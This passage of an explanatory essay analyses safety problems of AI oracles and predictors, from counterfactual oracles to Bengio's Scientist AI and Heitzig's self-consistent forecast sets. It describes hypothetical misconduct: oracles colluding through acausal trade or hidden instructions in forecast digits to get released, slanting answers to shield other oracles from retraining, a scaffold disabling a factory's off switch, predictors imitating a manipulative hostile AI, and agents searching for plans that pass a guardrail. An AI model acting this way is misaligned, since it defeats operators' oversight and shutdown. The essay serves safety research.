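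An oracle scored on one forecast has no unfinished list of problems and no way to alter a shutdown script, so the results don't show that it would resist shutdown. But they matter if developers build an oracle by asking a general-purpose model for forecasts, because that model may bring habits from its training on tasks. Agents can also try to learn how people score them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, it found that the agents' main motive was to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked.

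## Several oracles, and other AI systems inside the prediction

Suppose training produces the predictor its designers wanted, a counterfactual oracle that honestly describes a world where nobody reads its answer. Hiding that answer doesn't prevent people in that world from reading other oracles' answers, or prevent another AI from writing the text the oracle has to predict.

### Asking a second oracle after an erasure

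Say Alice asks an oracle about next week's petrol shortage, an erasure hides the answer, and she puts the same question to a second oracle. Call the two erasure events *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>. The first oracle does best by reporting E(*F* given *E*<sub>1</sub>), and in most worlds where *E*<sub>1</sub> happens, Alice reads the second oracle's answer. That answer is 20%, she publishes it, and the drivers' reaction raises the chance of a shortage to 28%. If the second answer also has a 1% chance of erasure, the first oracle's best report is

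0.99 × 28% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 27.9%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that Alice actually wants E(*F* given *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>), the forecast for a world that neither oracle has influenced. In this example, that forecast is 20%.

The problem gets worse if she keeps asking until she gets an answer. Each oracle then predicts a world where she reads an answer much like its own, so the only stable report is 1/3, the self-consistent value.

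Alice's duty to wait until the question has resolved therefore covers every oracle she could consult, and it must also cover related questions. For instance, an answer about next week's petrol sales would reveal much of a hidden forecast about shortages. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want all their answers and to ask again in different words, so training would end up rewarding predictions about a world the oracle did influence.

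Alice can't impose this rule on other people. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that people will see the other's forecast but not its own. Rubi and Johannes argue that only self-consistent predictions are stable under this arrangement.

That is a little too strong. Suppose several companies run petrol oracles, each forecast reaches an equal share of the drivers, and a driver who sees no forecast reacts as if it had been 0. The original petrol market then gives these results:

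| Number of oracles | What each one reports | Chance of a shortage once drivers read them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% |
| 10 | 31.3% | 32.5% |
| Very many | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The reports approach the self-consistent answer only as the number of oracles grows. But if drivers who miss one company's forecast read another's, the reports reach 1/3 with only two oracles.

The companies could hide all their forecasts at once by using the same random draw. With two companies, separate 1% draws would hide both forecasts once in 10,000 questions, while a shared draw would hide both once in 100. Sharing a draw requires competitors to cooperate. Rubi and Johannes suggest instead that the oracle predict a world where it has been replaced by a much simpler oracle that always gives the same probabilities. If the stand-in always gives 20%, the prediction is 28%, and there is no loop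 to resolve, but somebody has to choose the stand-in. Predicting a world where no oracle can exist would also avoid the loop, but nobody knows how to train an oracle to do this, because no real episode takes place in such a world.

### Safe answers that combine into an unsafe message

Low-bandwidth oracles, which can only pick from a short list of permitted answers, have a different problem. Suppose Alice trusts any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but her question has 1,024 possible answers. She might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. She has checked all 32 answers on her list, but not the 1,024 possible pairs, and one of those pairs might persuade her to release both oracles.

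Armstrong and O'Rourke propose rewarding and terminating the first oracle before running the second, which requires checking the first half of the answer on its own. If Alice wants to know which of 1,024 computers is causing a fault, the first oracle can name one of 32 racks. She disconnects the rack, sees whether the fault goes away, and rewards the oracle accordingly. The oracle then has no reason to help with a message that only takes effect later. If she wants to know which of 1,024 shares will do best this year, she can't check the first half until December, when the second half is useless. Both oracles have to wait for their reward, and both gain if the combined message gets them released.

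The remedy removes the first oracle's motive, but Alice still reads 10 bits. If one pair in the 1,024 is dangerous and the honest first half is equally likely to be any of the 32, it begins the dangerous message about 3% of the time, and the second oracle then only has to finish it. (This calculation is an illustration, not a published result.)

Two oracles can collude in this way without any unusual reasoning. If the second sees the first's answer before choosing its own, the first can supply half of the message and rely on the second to complete it out of self-interest. Running them at the same time in separate boxes helps, because each then has to guess whether the other will cooperate. But an oracle that expects the other to cooperate still gains by cooperating.

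A single oracle raises much the same issue if it answers many questions. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, considers an extreme design proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which the oracle can only answer yes or no and the operators reset it after every answer. The reset erases its memory of earlier answers. But each copy runs the same program, so a copy that could infer its place in the sequence, perhaps from the date or the wording of the question, might work out which bit of a joint message to send.

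### Coordination without communication

Copies that can't communicate might still cooperate by predicting each other. The entry *Acausal trade* defines the term as a trade in which two agents each benefit by working out what the other wants and doing it, even if they can't affect each other. The idea came out of a debate about the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. A player who expects a similar opponent to reason the same way may treat its own choice as evidence about the opponent's, and cooperate.

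Counterfactual oracles could face a dilemma. Suppose one forecasts petrol prices and another wheat prices, and each expects a score of 0.75 for an honest forecast. Either could hide instructions for building a hostile AI in the last digits of its forecast, lowering its score by a millionth of a point. The petrol oracle gains nothing from its own instructions, because its reward is fixed at 0 whenever people read them. But when an erasure hides the petrol forecast, people will probably still read the wheat forecast, and an AI built from the instructions in it could steer petrol prices to match the hidden petrol forecast exactly. If both oracles include instructions and each has a 1% chance of erasure, each expects a score of about 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.9975 when its own answer is scored.

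The same bargain could make oracles harder to correct. Within an episode, a counterfactual oracle has no reason to protect itself from retraining, but it might slant its answers to protect another oracle that it expected to do the same in return.

The argument needs three premises, and designers can attack each of them:

| Premise | Design choice that removes it | What may bring it back |
|---|---|---|
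| The oracles reason alike, so one's choice is evidence about the other's | Run only one oracle, or build the others very differently | Other organisations run copies or similar models |
| A system released through one episode can raise a score in another | Finish each episode before starting the next | Forecasts for next year keep their episodes open for a year |
| The oracle counts such evidence as a reason to choose an answer | Use an oracle that considers only what its answer causes | Training may produce the other kind |

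The last row is the hardest to secure. Rubi and Johannes hope that training yields causal reasoners by default, but both kinds of reasoner score equally well in training. Hubinger and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to control which decision theory a model learns, if "decision theory" is even the right description of what it learns.

A causal oracle can also join the bargain if the other oracle is already committed to it. Suppose the wheat forecast is certain to contain instructions, and the AI built from them would steer the petrol price to exactly the number whose last digits contain the petrol oracle's instructions. That number is then the most accurate forecast, so a causal petrol oracle would choose it. One repair is to have the oracle first work out what the others would do if it gave a harmless default answer, and then choose its best answer to that. The wheat oracle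 gets nothing in return from a default answer, so it has no reason to include instructions, and the bargain fails. This repair doesn't work if the wheat oracle will include instructions whatever the petrol oracle does.

All of this is theoretical, since it requires oracles that can model each other in detail and predict what a reader would build from a few stray digits, and no experiment has shown anything close to that. Treating one's own choice as evidence is less speculative, because Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents did something similar.

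### Predicting what a hostile AI would write

A single myopic predictor with no incentive to trade can still output a hostile message if that message is the correct prediction. Hubinger and colleagues treat prompting a language model as conditioning it on an observation. The model infers what kind of world would have produced the prompt, then predicts what comes next.

Suppose operators ask a predictor for a complete solution to the AI alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), dated one year from now. People are very unlikely to write one that soon, but a misaligned superintelligence might have published a fake one to manipulate whoever asked. For illustration, suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to people writing a real solution by then, and 1 in 1,000 to a hostile AI publishing a fake. The fake is then ten times as likely, so about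 91% of the predictor's answers would imitate the hostile AI.

This predictor has no incentive to resist shutdown or retraining, but its answer may still contain the best argument against both that it can produce, because the imagined author would write one. It therefore fails the test against manipulating users, even though it has no goal that the manipulation would serve. Hubinger and colleagues add that this can happen even if the predictor has never seen a hostile superintelligence and isn't one itself. They compare it to a human researcher doing their best to act as one, whose advice nobody should trust. The comparison seems fair, although readers are more likely to catch a manipulator who is no cleverer than they are.

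The danger depends on the model working backwards from text to the world that produced it. When Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues posted the first part of their paper on a forum, a reader called this assumption extremely strong and doubted it. One of the researchers replied that it was only a conceptual handle and that they didn't expect models to literally make such inferences. Models of the time also seemed unlikely to predict the future at all. One version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, though it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100.

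### Why hiding the answer does not help

Erasure stops the oracle's answer from influencing what the oracle predicts, but it doesn't stop harmful influence from another source. In the contest entry about a message from one week later, the message's author could be a hostile AI that had seized control in the silent world, where nobody reads the oracle's answer.

If the chance of such a takeover is 1% a year, a single one-week question carries a risk of about 0.02%. But if the operators in the silent world consult a fresh oracle every week before writing their message, each message can pass on the one from the week after, so a hostile AI's message could be relayed back from decades ahead. Over 30 years the risk is about 26%. Operators can break this chain by committing to use no oracle for a week after any erasure. The hostile AI would also need a motive to send the message, since doing so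 gains it nothing in its own world and helps only in a world where people read the answer.

Hiding an oracle's answers can increase the risk. If people rely on oracles to keep other AI systems safe, they lack that help in a world where the answers are hidden, so an AI takeover may be more likely there. Hubinger and colleagues also note that people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a model told that they have done so might conclude that a hostile AI is already in charge. Asking the model to assume that a random draw hid the answer makes the missing answer less suspicious, but the model may suspect that something tampered with the draw. Other predictors in that world may also still publish forecasts. For these reasons, Hubinger and colleagues think operators probably need predictions of a world without any powerful AI systems.

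### Asking about worlds with fewer AIs

Operators could restrict predictions to the near future, or add a condition that makes advanced AI less likely, such as a disaster at the chip factories. Hubinger and colleagues even consider a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive to continue their work. How unlikely such a condition can safely be depends on the probability the model assigns to a hostile superintelligence already existing and being able to fake any evidence. If that probability is still 1 in 1,000, a factory disaster with a 1% chance is mostly genuine, with a hostile AI behind about 9% of cases. If the operators also ask for a breakthrough that has a 1% chance after such a disaster, the genuine explanation falls to 1 in 10,000 and the hostile one is again ten times as likely. The operators may not notice, because these probabilities are the model's, not their own.

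Splitting the work into many modest requests keeps each one plausible, but the operators can't feed one answer into the next request, because a year of research appearing overnight is itself suspicious. More requests also increase the risk of a bad answer. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of imitating a hostile AI, the operators should expect about one such answer per 100 requests.

Predicting the past moves the limit back to a time when a hidden superintelligence was much less likely. But a model trained only on old data lacks what people have learned since, while the data for a recently trained model shows that an imaginary 2020 war never happened, so the model may treat the request as fiction or as evidence of manipulation. Even a model trained only on old data might use its own existence as evidence and predict histories that lead to its creation.

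Some remedies allow for the possibility that an AI wrote the predicted text. Operators could add the condition that developers built their AIs by a safe method, but they would need to know such a method, and could then perhaps use it directly. They could accept only machine-checkable proofs, but very few useful answers take that form, and the checker may have flaws. Hubinger and colleagues also consider asking for less a remedy. Operators would try progressively less likely conditions and stop when the answers no longer improve, because a request beyond the model's ability adds risk without benefit. This keeps their requests within what some conceivable group of humans could produce. Beyond that, the model will almost certainly predict text written by an AI, and conditioning is no longer safe.

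### What AI-written text changes

Hubinger and colleagues warned in January 2023 that as AIs wrote more of the internet, an article would be more likely to have an AI author. They had asked a version of GPT-3.5 to continue an article on the future of AI, and the continuation ended with a statement that an AI writer had produced the article. This was a single sample, and the model's extra training may have taught it to call itself an AI. By 2026, people were routinely using language models to write articles, reports and code, so a good predictor can hardly treat human authorship as the default.

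This doesn't by itself make a hostile author more likely. The chance of a hostile AI author is the chance that an AI wrote the text times the chance that such an AI is hostile. If AI authorship rose from 1% to 50% and the second factor stayed the same, the risk would be 50 times as high. But most of the new text presumably comes from assistants doing what their users asked, which lowers the second factor, perhaps by nearly as much. The change matters more for requests at the edge of human ability. Hubinger and colleagues compare them to an exceptionally strong game of chess, which would have suggested brilliant human players in 1990 but almost certainly meant a computer by 2022. As AI systems get better at research, a request for exceptional research increasingly suggests an AI author.

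It also weakens one of the remedies, which is to remove all AI-written text from the training data in the hope that the model learns never to predict an AI's output. A few missed texts are enough to contradict that lesson, and filtering has become harder now that many documents mix human and machine writing. A hostile AI could also get around even a perfect filter by persuading people to write what it wanted.

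## Training a predictor without feedback from its effects

A predictor that continues a text has to imitate whoever would have written it, even if that is a hostile AI. Operators could avoid this by instead asking a predictor how likely a statement is to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, describes such a predictor, the core of a system called Scientist AI. Its training never uses the effects of its answers, so training does not teach it to steer events. Bengio and colleagues support the design with mathematical arguments, but they do not report a working system and have not measured the quantities in their safety bound.

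### Separating what people claim from what is true

A model that learns to predict human text also learns the patterns people use to persuade, entertain and sell things. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out that even a false statement contains something true, which is that a particular source made it at a particular time. The Scientist AI system therefore converts its training data before learning from it, a step the researchers call contextualisation. Ordinary text becomes a record of the form "someone claimed *x*", with the source and date. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements count as facts.

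The Predictor then has to estimate whether *x* is true. If the internet filled with pages saying the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to output that claim. The Predictor would learn more about the people who make the claim, while the claim itself would still fit badly with the rest of the data. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes hidden facts that might account for a record. Whenever somebody claims *x*, its proposals must include "*x* is true". This gives the Predictor practice with factual questions even in subjects where the data is almost all claims.

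A document in which a hostile AI proposes a solution to the alignment problem would also count only as a claim, and operators could ask how likely the solution is to work. Fornasiere and colleagues use a generator to propose solutions, and it is allowed to produce misleading arguments as long as a neutral estimator evaluates them. The protection depends on the estimator checking each text before operators read it, because a persuasive text could influence them.

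Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but don't give a finished procedure. They also assume that a factual question keeps its intended meaning in subjects with few direct measurements, and suggest testing this with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. Their Predictor would not start from an existing language model, which rules out the easiest way to build one.

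### A target that ignores what the answers bring about

The Predictor, *Q*, receives a context *x* and a statement *y*, and training pushes its answer towards

*P*<sub>n</sub>(*y* given *x*) = *P*<sub>0</sub>(*y* given *x* and *D*<sub>n</sub>).

Here *D*<sub>n</sub> is a fixed dataset of *n* records. The prior *P*<sub>0</sub> assigns probability to a very wide range of causal models of the world and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. Updating it on the data gives the Bayesian posterior *P*<sub>n</sub>. Training minimises a loss *J* that is zero only if *Q* matches *P*<sub>n</sub> on every question. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it reports this posterior, so an honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

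Training is *consequence-invariant* if no part of it rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its answers. This applies to the loss, the network's update rule and the choice among saved versions. It rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also rules out keeping whichever version has the lowest error in use, because that would favour the false petrol forecast of 0. The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. One way to arrange this is to train its beliefs about causes only on the existing records and derive its forecasts from those beliefs, without letting forecast errors change them.

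The condition also has a formal version, based on symmetry. If we relabel future events without changing the past or any prior probabilities, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. In one example, a number moves up or down at each step, and the published forecasts influence its direction. A predictor with this symmetry can't push the number towards 5 from every position, because the mirror image of that behaviour pushes it towards −5. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it can push the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

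A preference for predictable outcomes might satisfy the formal condition in the same way (this is an inference from the definitions), because swapping "shortage" and "no shortage" leaves a market exactly as predictable as before. The plain ban on using consequences in training therefore has to exclude this preference, which caused most of the trouble for factual oracles.

### Forecasting the effect of its own answer

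The Predictor can take its own influence into account, because the question can specify which answer the system will release. In the notation of causal models, it estimates

*Q*(*y* given *x*, do(answer = *q*)),

where "do" means that something sets the answer to *q* from outside. In the original petrol market, the correct response is 20% if the question specifies an announcement of 0, 28% for an announcement of 20%, and 40% for an announcement of 50%.

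A factual oracle improved its score by announcing 0 because this calmed the drivers and made the outcome easier to predict. Here, the announcement is part of the question, so the Predictor can't choose it. The event's variance is fixed before the Predictor responds, and the Predictor can improve its score only by reducing its error.

The scaffold, ordinary code around the Predictor, then looks for an announcement that matches the Predictor's forecast once that forecast accounts for the announcement's effect. In this market, that announcement is 1/3. If several announcements qualify, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people have audited. Heitzig would rather remove this freedom of choice, as the next section discusses.

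Setting the answer from outside changes the Predictor's forecasts of the future but not its beliefs about the past. A predictor that instead treated its answer as evidence could infer what its copies had done, as the acausal predictor did.

Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such questions accurately remains an open problem. If nobody has ever announced 50% in this market, the data doesn't show how drivers would react. The blank-screen oracle had the same difficulty. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases in which forecasts influence outcomes, and they assume that the mechanisms behind future events have operated in the past. If the Predictor misjudges a reaction, its forecast will be wrong, but it still gains nothing by influencing the market.

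### The bound on dangerous predictors

A trained network will never match the posterior exactly, and its errors might happen to add up to serious harm. The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces such a network.

The designers first choose a harmful event *H*. One example in the paper is the system reducing people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, perhaps by persuading operators to disable monitoring. A Predictor is *dangerous* if using it, with a guardrail that withholds risky answers, raises the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen limit compared with a Predictor that never answers. (The log-odds of an event with probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).) These probabilities come from the posterior *P*<sub>n</sub>, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count.

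Next, the theorem groups all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, and defines two quantities:

- *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are drawn at random, as they are before training.
- *C*<sub>bad</sub> is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band.

At every step of training,

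P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>.

As a hypothetical example, if at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a thousand. If training could multiply the fraction by a million, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing.

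The proof shows that the dangerous fraction after training is at most *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub> within each band, so the average over all bands can't be higher. Showing that this product is small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. They propose searching narrow loss bands for dangerous networks. Finding many would refute a claim that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

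### Are dangerous predictors rare?

Harmful Predictors are expected to be rare because the relevant harms require many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, the Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and *H* is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. Suppose this takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

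This tiny number depends on the errors being independent, which the theorem doesn't assume. A single flaw, such as a general tendency to underestimate slow psychological harm, could produce all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in 100 had that flaw, the dangerous fraction would be about one in 100. The paper's appendix recognises a similar problem, that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalises.

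A random network that forecast elections well would be just as surprising as one that pursued a complicated harmful plan. *R*<sub>shell</sub> also covers the bands with very low loss, which contain almost no random networks. The important question in those bands is how many of the few networks that predict well are also dangerous. This question is close to the dispute in an earlier section over whether a deceptive model is simpler than a genuine predictor, and the theorem doesn't settle it.

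The assumption about *C*<sub>bad</sub> has somewhat better support. If no training signal depends on consequences, training can favour dangerous networks only by accident, for example because they have unusual gradients. Researchers could partly check this by testing whether the features that guide training also predict which networks are dangerous.

Two more assumptions concern the target, the posterior. The first is that nobody chose the prior or the data to make the posterior cause harm. The second is that the posterior, used with the guardrail, is safe enough. If both hold, there is a simpler result that doesn't need *C*<sub>bad</sub>. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior is. The main theorem matters because people will use networks that aren't yet that close to the posterior.

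### Three objections to the bound

Training might produce an optimiser inside the network with its own goals. One argument in the forum discussion of *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* is that the best predictor of past data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. Bengio and colleagues reply that errors must form a coordinated pattern to be dangerous, whether they come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary inaccuracy, and that such patterns are rare at each level of loss. This reply depends on *R*<sub>shell</sub> being small. If good predictors tend to be consequentialists, the low-loss bands may contain many dangerous predictors.

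A reader of *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, an earlier proposal for Scientist AI, raised a related concern that applies even if the system has no hidden goals. A powerful system will probably form hypotheses about itself, and mismatches between its world model and reality could have the same effect as persistent goals. Bengio and colleagues would answer that only errors aligned with *H* are dangerous, but a mistaken belief that affects thousands of answers already coordinates them to some extent.

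A deceptive network would also benefit from being able to tell when it was in training. LawZero's *Research* page describes an experiment on language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity either by masking parts of it, as a training method called dropout does, or by adding random noise. The models could detect and locate the disturbance, often perfectly, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds. The researchers discuss the possibility that dropout could reveal to a model that it is in training, whatever the data looks like. The experiment doesn't show that any model used such a signal to deceive.

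The next objection is that a network may represent facts that don't appear in its answers, which researchers call the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer helps because it must state the facts behind a forecast in ordinary language. The Predictor's probabilities for those facts feed into the forecast, so an argument that doesn't support its conclusion creates inconsistencies that the loss penalises. Bengio and colleagues concede that knowledge that can't be put into words could remain hidden, but say that their bound doesn't require a full solution, because hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to coordinated errors. For corrigibility, however, even one omission can matter, because a network might internally represent that the off switch is broken and still report a 1% chance of a fault.

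Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a dataset this large. Bengio and colleagues reply that approximating it causes errors but doesn't create a reward for steering the world, and that operators can use wider safety margins and withhold uncertain answers. They are most concerned about confident errors, such as a reported risk below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. If the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people typically ask, the share of such errors falls towards zero. Unusual questions, which probably include those about shutting the system down, may still get confidently wrong answers.

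### From one training run to the next

The effects of released answers can't influence the current training run, but Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add the later outcomes to the next run's dataset as ordinary records. They point out that the current run doesn't reward attempts to manipulate future data. Feedback might still return over several runs, though this is an inference from their definitions.

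New data doesn't necessarily cause a problem if each record includes what the system announced. The next Predictor learns that shortages occurred 28% of the time after an announcement of 20%, and it can still correctly estimate the chance of a shortage after an announcement of 0. If the records leave out the announcements, it may treat 28% as the normal rate, and its answers may drift, as the petrol forecaster's did when operators repeatedly refitted it.

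A Predictor's answers can also affect which records exist. If a false forecast keeps drivers off Route A, as in the earlier traffic example, the next Predictor may have no data to correct it. Over many generations, errors that prevent their own correction will outlast other errors, even though no training run rewarded them. The formal symmetry condition doesn't detect this because it relabels only future events, and by the second run the effects of the first Predictor's answers are in the past.

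The feedback becomes much stronger if developers compare how different Predictors perform in use and base the next generation on the best one. The ban on consequences covers choosing among saved versions within a run, and choosing a prior or a network design between runs has the same effect. Suppose each candidate has a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous candidate always looks best in use. The chance that developers pick a dangerous one is then about 1% with ten candidates and about 63% with 1,000. The closest experimental evidence comes from Krueger and colleagues, whose tiny networks learned to influence their own data once the researchers selected among them.

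Developers can reduce this risk by recording every released answer, deciding in advance which outcomes will enter the dataset, and comparing generations of the predictor only on questions whose answers nobody has read. The last step again requires withholding some answers from users.

### The design against the five tests

A Predictor that matched the posterior would do well on most of the tests, but each leaves something open:

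| Test | With an exact posterior | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | It gains nothing by staying on | A true forecast may persuade operators to keep it running |
| Retraining | It has no reward to protect | Developers may select for influence between runs |
| Manipulation | It can't choose the announcement for its effect | True answers can mislead, and false records can distort the data |
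| Reporting faults | It answers honestly if the scaffold asks | It volunteers nothing, and some knowledge may stay hidden |
| Systems built from its answers | It can estimate how risky a design is | The bound doesn't cover what people build |

For a trained network, the entries in the middle column hold only to the extent that the network matches the posterior, and the bound covers only the large, coordinated failures.

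The design has an advantage over the counterfactual oracle in detecting faults. The scaffold can query the Predictor before every release about whether the off switch works, and nobody has to inspect the switch to score the answer. The Predictor still needs evidence about the switch, such as its latest test results. Without such evidence, an honest answer is only an estimate of how often such switches fail.

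Shutdown is a harder case. Suppose the Predictor correctly forecasts that turning the system off tonight will disrupt a hospital. The guardrail may block this true and important warning if *H* includes anything that makes operators reluctant to use the off switch. Limiting *H* to the physical ability to use the switch would allow the warning, but also many other true statements that discourage shutdown.

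### The predictor as a guardrail

The Predictor itself serves as the guardrail by answering questions about harm. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor for the probability of *H* if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of *H* by at least a set threshold. For example, a threshold of 0.5 would block an answer that raised the risk from 1% to 2%, since the log-odds would rise by about 0.70. An increase from 0.001% to 0.002% would raise the log-odds by almost the same amount, so the rule depends mostly on relative risk.

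Small increases in risk can add up. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds by 0.05, far below the threshold, and the effects accumulate, the total increase of 5 takes a 1% risk to about 60%. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of the whole series of answers as a separate assumption that designers must check, and suggest giving the system a fixed risk budget. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be false for a system that warns people about floods.

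LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the Predictor as a way to monitor other AI systems and block their harmful actions. The interviewer Robert Wiblin, summarizing Bengio's ideas, also lists this as the near-term use and compares the Predictor to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

Monitoring an agent is harder than answering an ordinary user, because the agent may search for plans that pass the check. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 100,000, an agent that considers a million harmful plans will find about ten that pass. Even an entirely honest Predictor can make these errors, and the bound doesn't cover adversarial queries.

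### When users turn a tool into an agent

An old argument for oracles is that tools are safer than agents. A tool answers questions and leaves decisions to the user, so it needs no goals. The opposing argument is that users will turn tools into agents, because agents do more work per hour of human attention, and organisations that wait for a person to approve every step will fall behind.

Turning a predictor into an agent requires little new technology. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes how memory, access to tools and a program that repeatedly calls the model turn a passive text generator into a system that acts. Fornasiere and colleagues likewise note that a scaffold can give goals to a language model that has none as a predictor.

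An honest Predictor would work well in a scaffold that uses its predictions to choose actions. Suppose the scaffold's goal is to keep a factory at full output. It lists possible actions, asks the Predictor how likely each is to succeed, and carries out the best one. If ordinary maintenance has an 80% chance of success, and disabling the factory's remote off switch first raises that to 85%, the scaffold disables the switch. Although the Predictor answers truthfully and has no preference about the result, the combined system has the same reason to resist shutdown that Soares and colleagues found in agents generally. A guardrail could block this action if its definition of harm included disabling the switch.

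Bengio and colleagues accept that the combined system may be an agent, and their guarantee doesn't cover it. They argue that putting the agency in explicit, audited code is better than leaving it hidden in a network's parameters. They would allow the system to search databases or run programs to answer a question more accurately, provided that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of those actions. Users who want an agent may not accept that limit. LawZero lists agentic extensions among its research directions, which suggests that its researchers don't expect a pure oracle to be enough.

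The forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the proposal doesn't adequately address the consequences of success, and that it will run into the same kinds of alignment failure as agentic AI. The objection is too strong if it means that the Predictor has no advantage over an ordinary agent, because people can read and change a scaffold's goal, which they can't yet do with goals hidden in a network. But they still have to choose a goal and define the harms to avoid.

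Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that holds up under optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They say their own definition needn't be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. This is reasonable for an oracle that doesn't search for gaps in the definition. An agent whose plans must pass the guardrail may well search for them, so its operators need either a much better definition or people to review its plans before it acts.

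## Choosing among predictions that come true once announced

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, but the people who ask usually do read it. Heitzig objects that they knew this when they asked, so the oracle's premise was false from the start. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a different situation from the one they face. In the petrol market, the counterfactual answer is a 20% chance of a shortage, but the chance is 28% once drivers have read it. A hospital deciding how much fuel to keep in reserve needs the 28% figure.

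For warnings, though, an oracle should forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Suppose a dam has a 30% chance of failing this spring without a repair and a 1% chance with one, and engineers will repair it if the forecast is above 10%. A counterfactual oracle forecasts 30%, the engineers repair the dam, and the chance falls to 1%. The forecast no longer matches the actual chance, but it gave the engineers the information they needed. No forecast here is self-consistent, meaning still correct after it is announced, because any forecast above 10% makes the chance 1% and any other forecast leaves it at 30%.

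Heitzig's objection therefore applies mainly when people want to know what will happen after everyone has read the forecast. A self-consistent forecast would answer their question, but there may be several such forecasts.

### A choice that the question doesn't settle

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which affects how hard everyone works and how much money the startup raises. If the oracle announces 10%, the chance becomes 10%. Announcements of 80% and 90% also come true, although 80% is unstable because a slightly different announcement would start a drift away from it.

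As with the bank run, accuracy doesn't determine whether the oracle should report 10% or 90%, so it could choose between probable failure and probable success for any reason. Heitzig wants to take this choice away from the oracle.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, *C*, instead of one number. Let *f*(*C*) be the chance of success once it has reported *C*. Requiring only that *f*(*C*) be in *C* is too weak. The sets {10%} and {90%} both meet this requirement and have nothing in common, so there is no smallest set to report. The set of all probabilities also meets it, but gives the founder no information. The requirement also doesn't account for the possibility that an investor who reads "10% to 90%" will believe the 10% and act on it.

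Heitzig therefore asks for *strong self-consistency*:

*C* = {*f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C*}.

Here *C*′ stands for any narrower answer that a reader could adopt without contradicting the report. Whichever one a reader acts on, the resulting chance is in *C*, and every chance in *C* would result from acting on at least one of these answers.

Many sets may satisfy this equation, so the oracle needs a rule for picking one. Let *F*(*C*) be the set of reactions to all the subsets of *C*. Enlarging *C* only adds subsets, so *F*(*C*) never loses members. The Knaster–Tarski theorem therefore guarantees that *F* has a least fixed point, the smallest set *C* for which *F*(*C*) = *C*. The oracle reports that set.

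The empty set is a subset of every set, so *f*(∅) is always in the answer. Heitzig uses this value, the chance of success if the oracle declines to answer, as a baseline. If the report has no influence, every reaction is the same and the answer contains only a single ordinary forecast.

### Working out the founder's answer

The founder's baseline is 40%. In Heitzig's formula, people react to the middle of the reported range, but a wide range unsettles them and pulls the outcome back towards 40%. The calculation starts from the empty set and applies *F* repeatedly:

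1. Declining to answer gives 40%, so the set is {40%}.
2. Announcing 40% gives about 31%, so the set becomes {31%, 40%}.
3. Announcing 31% alone gives about 23%, and announcing both values gives about 27%, so both of those join the set.

The completed set contains every value from 10% to about 26%, plus isolated values between there and 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90%, although both would come true if announced. The baseline is below 80%, so each round of reactions lowers the prediction, and the calculation never reaches these optimistic answers.

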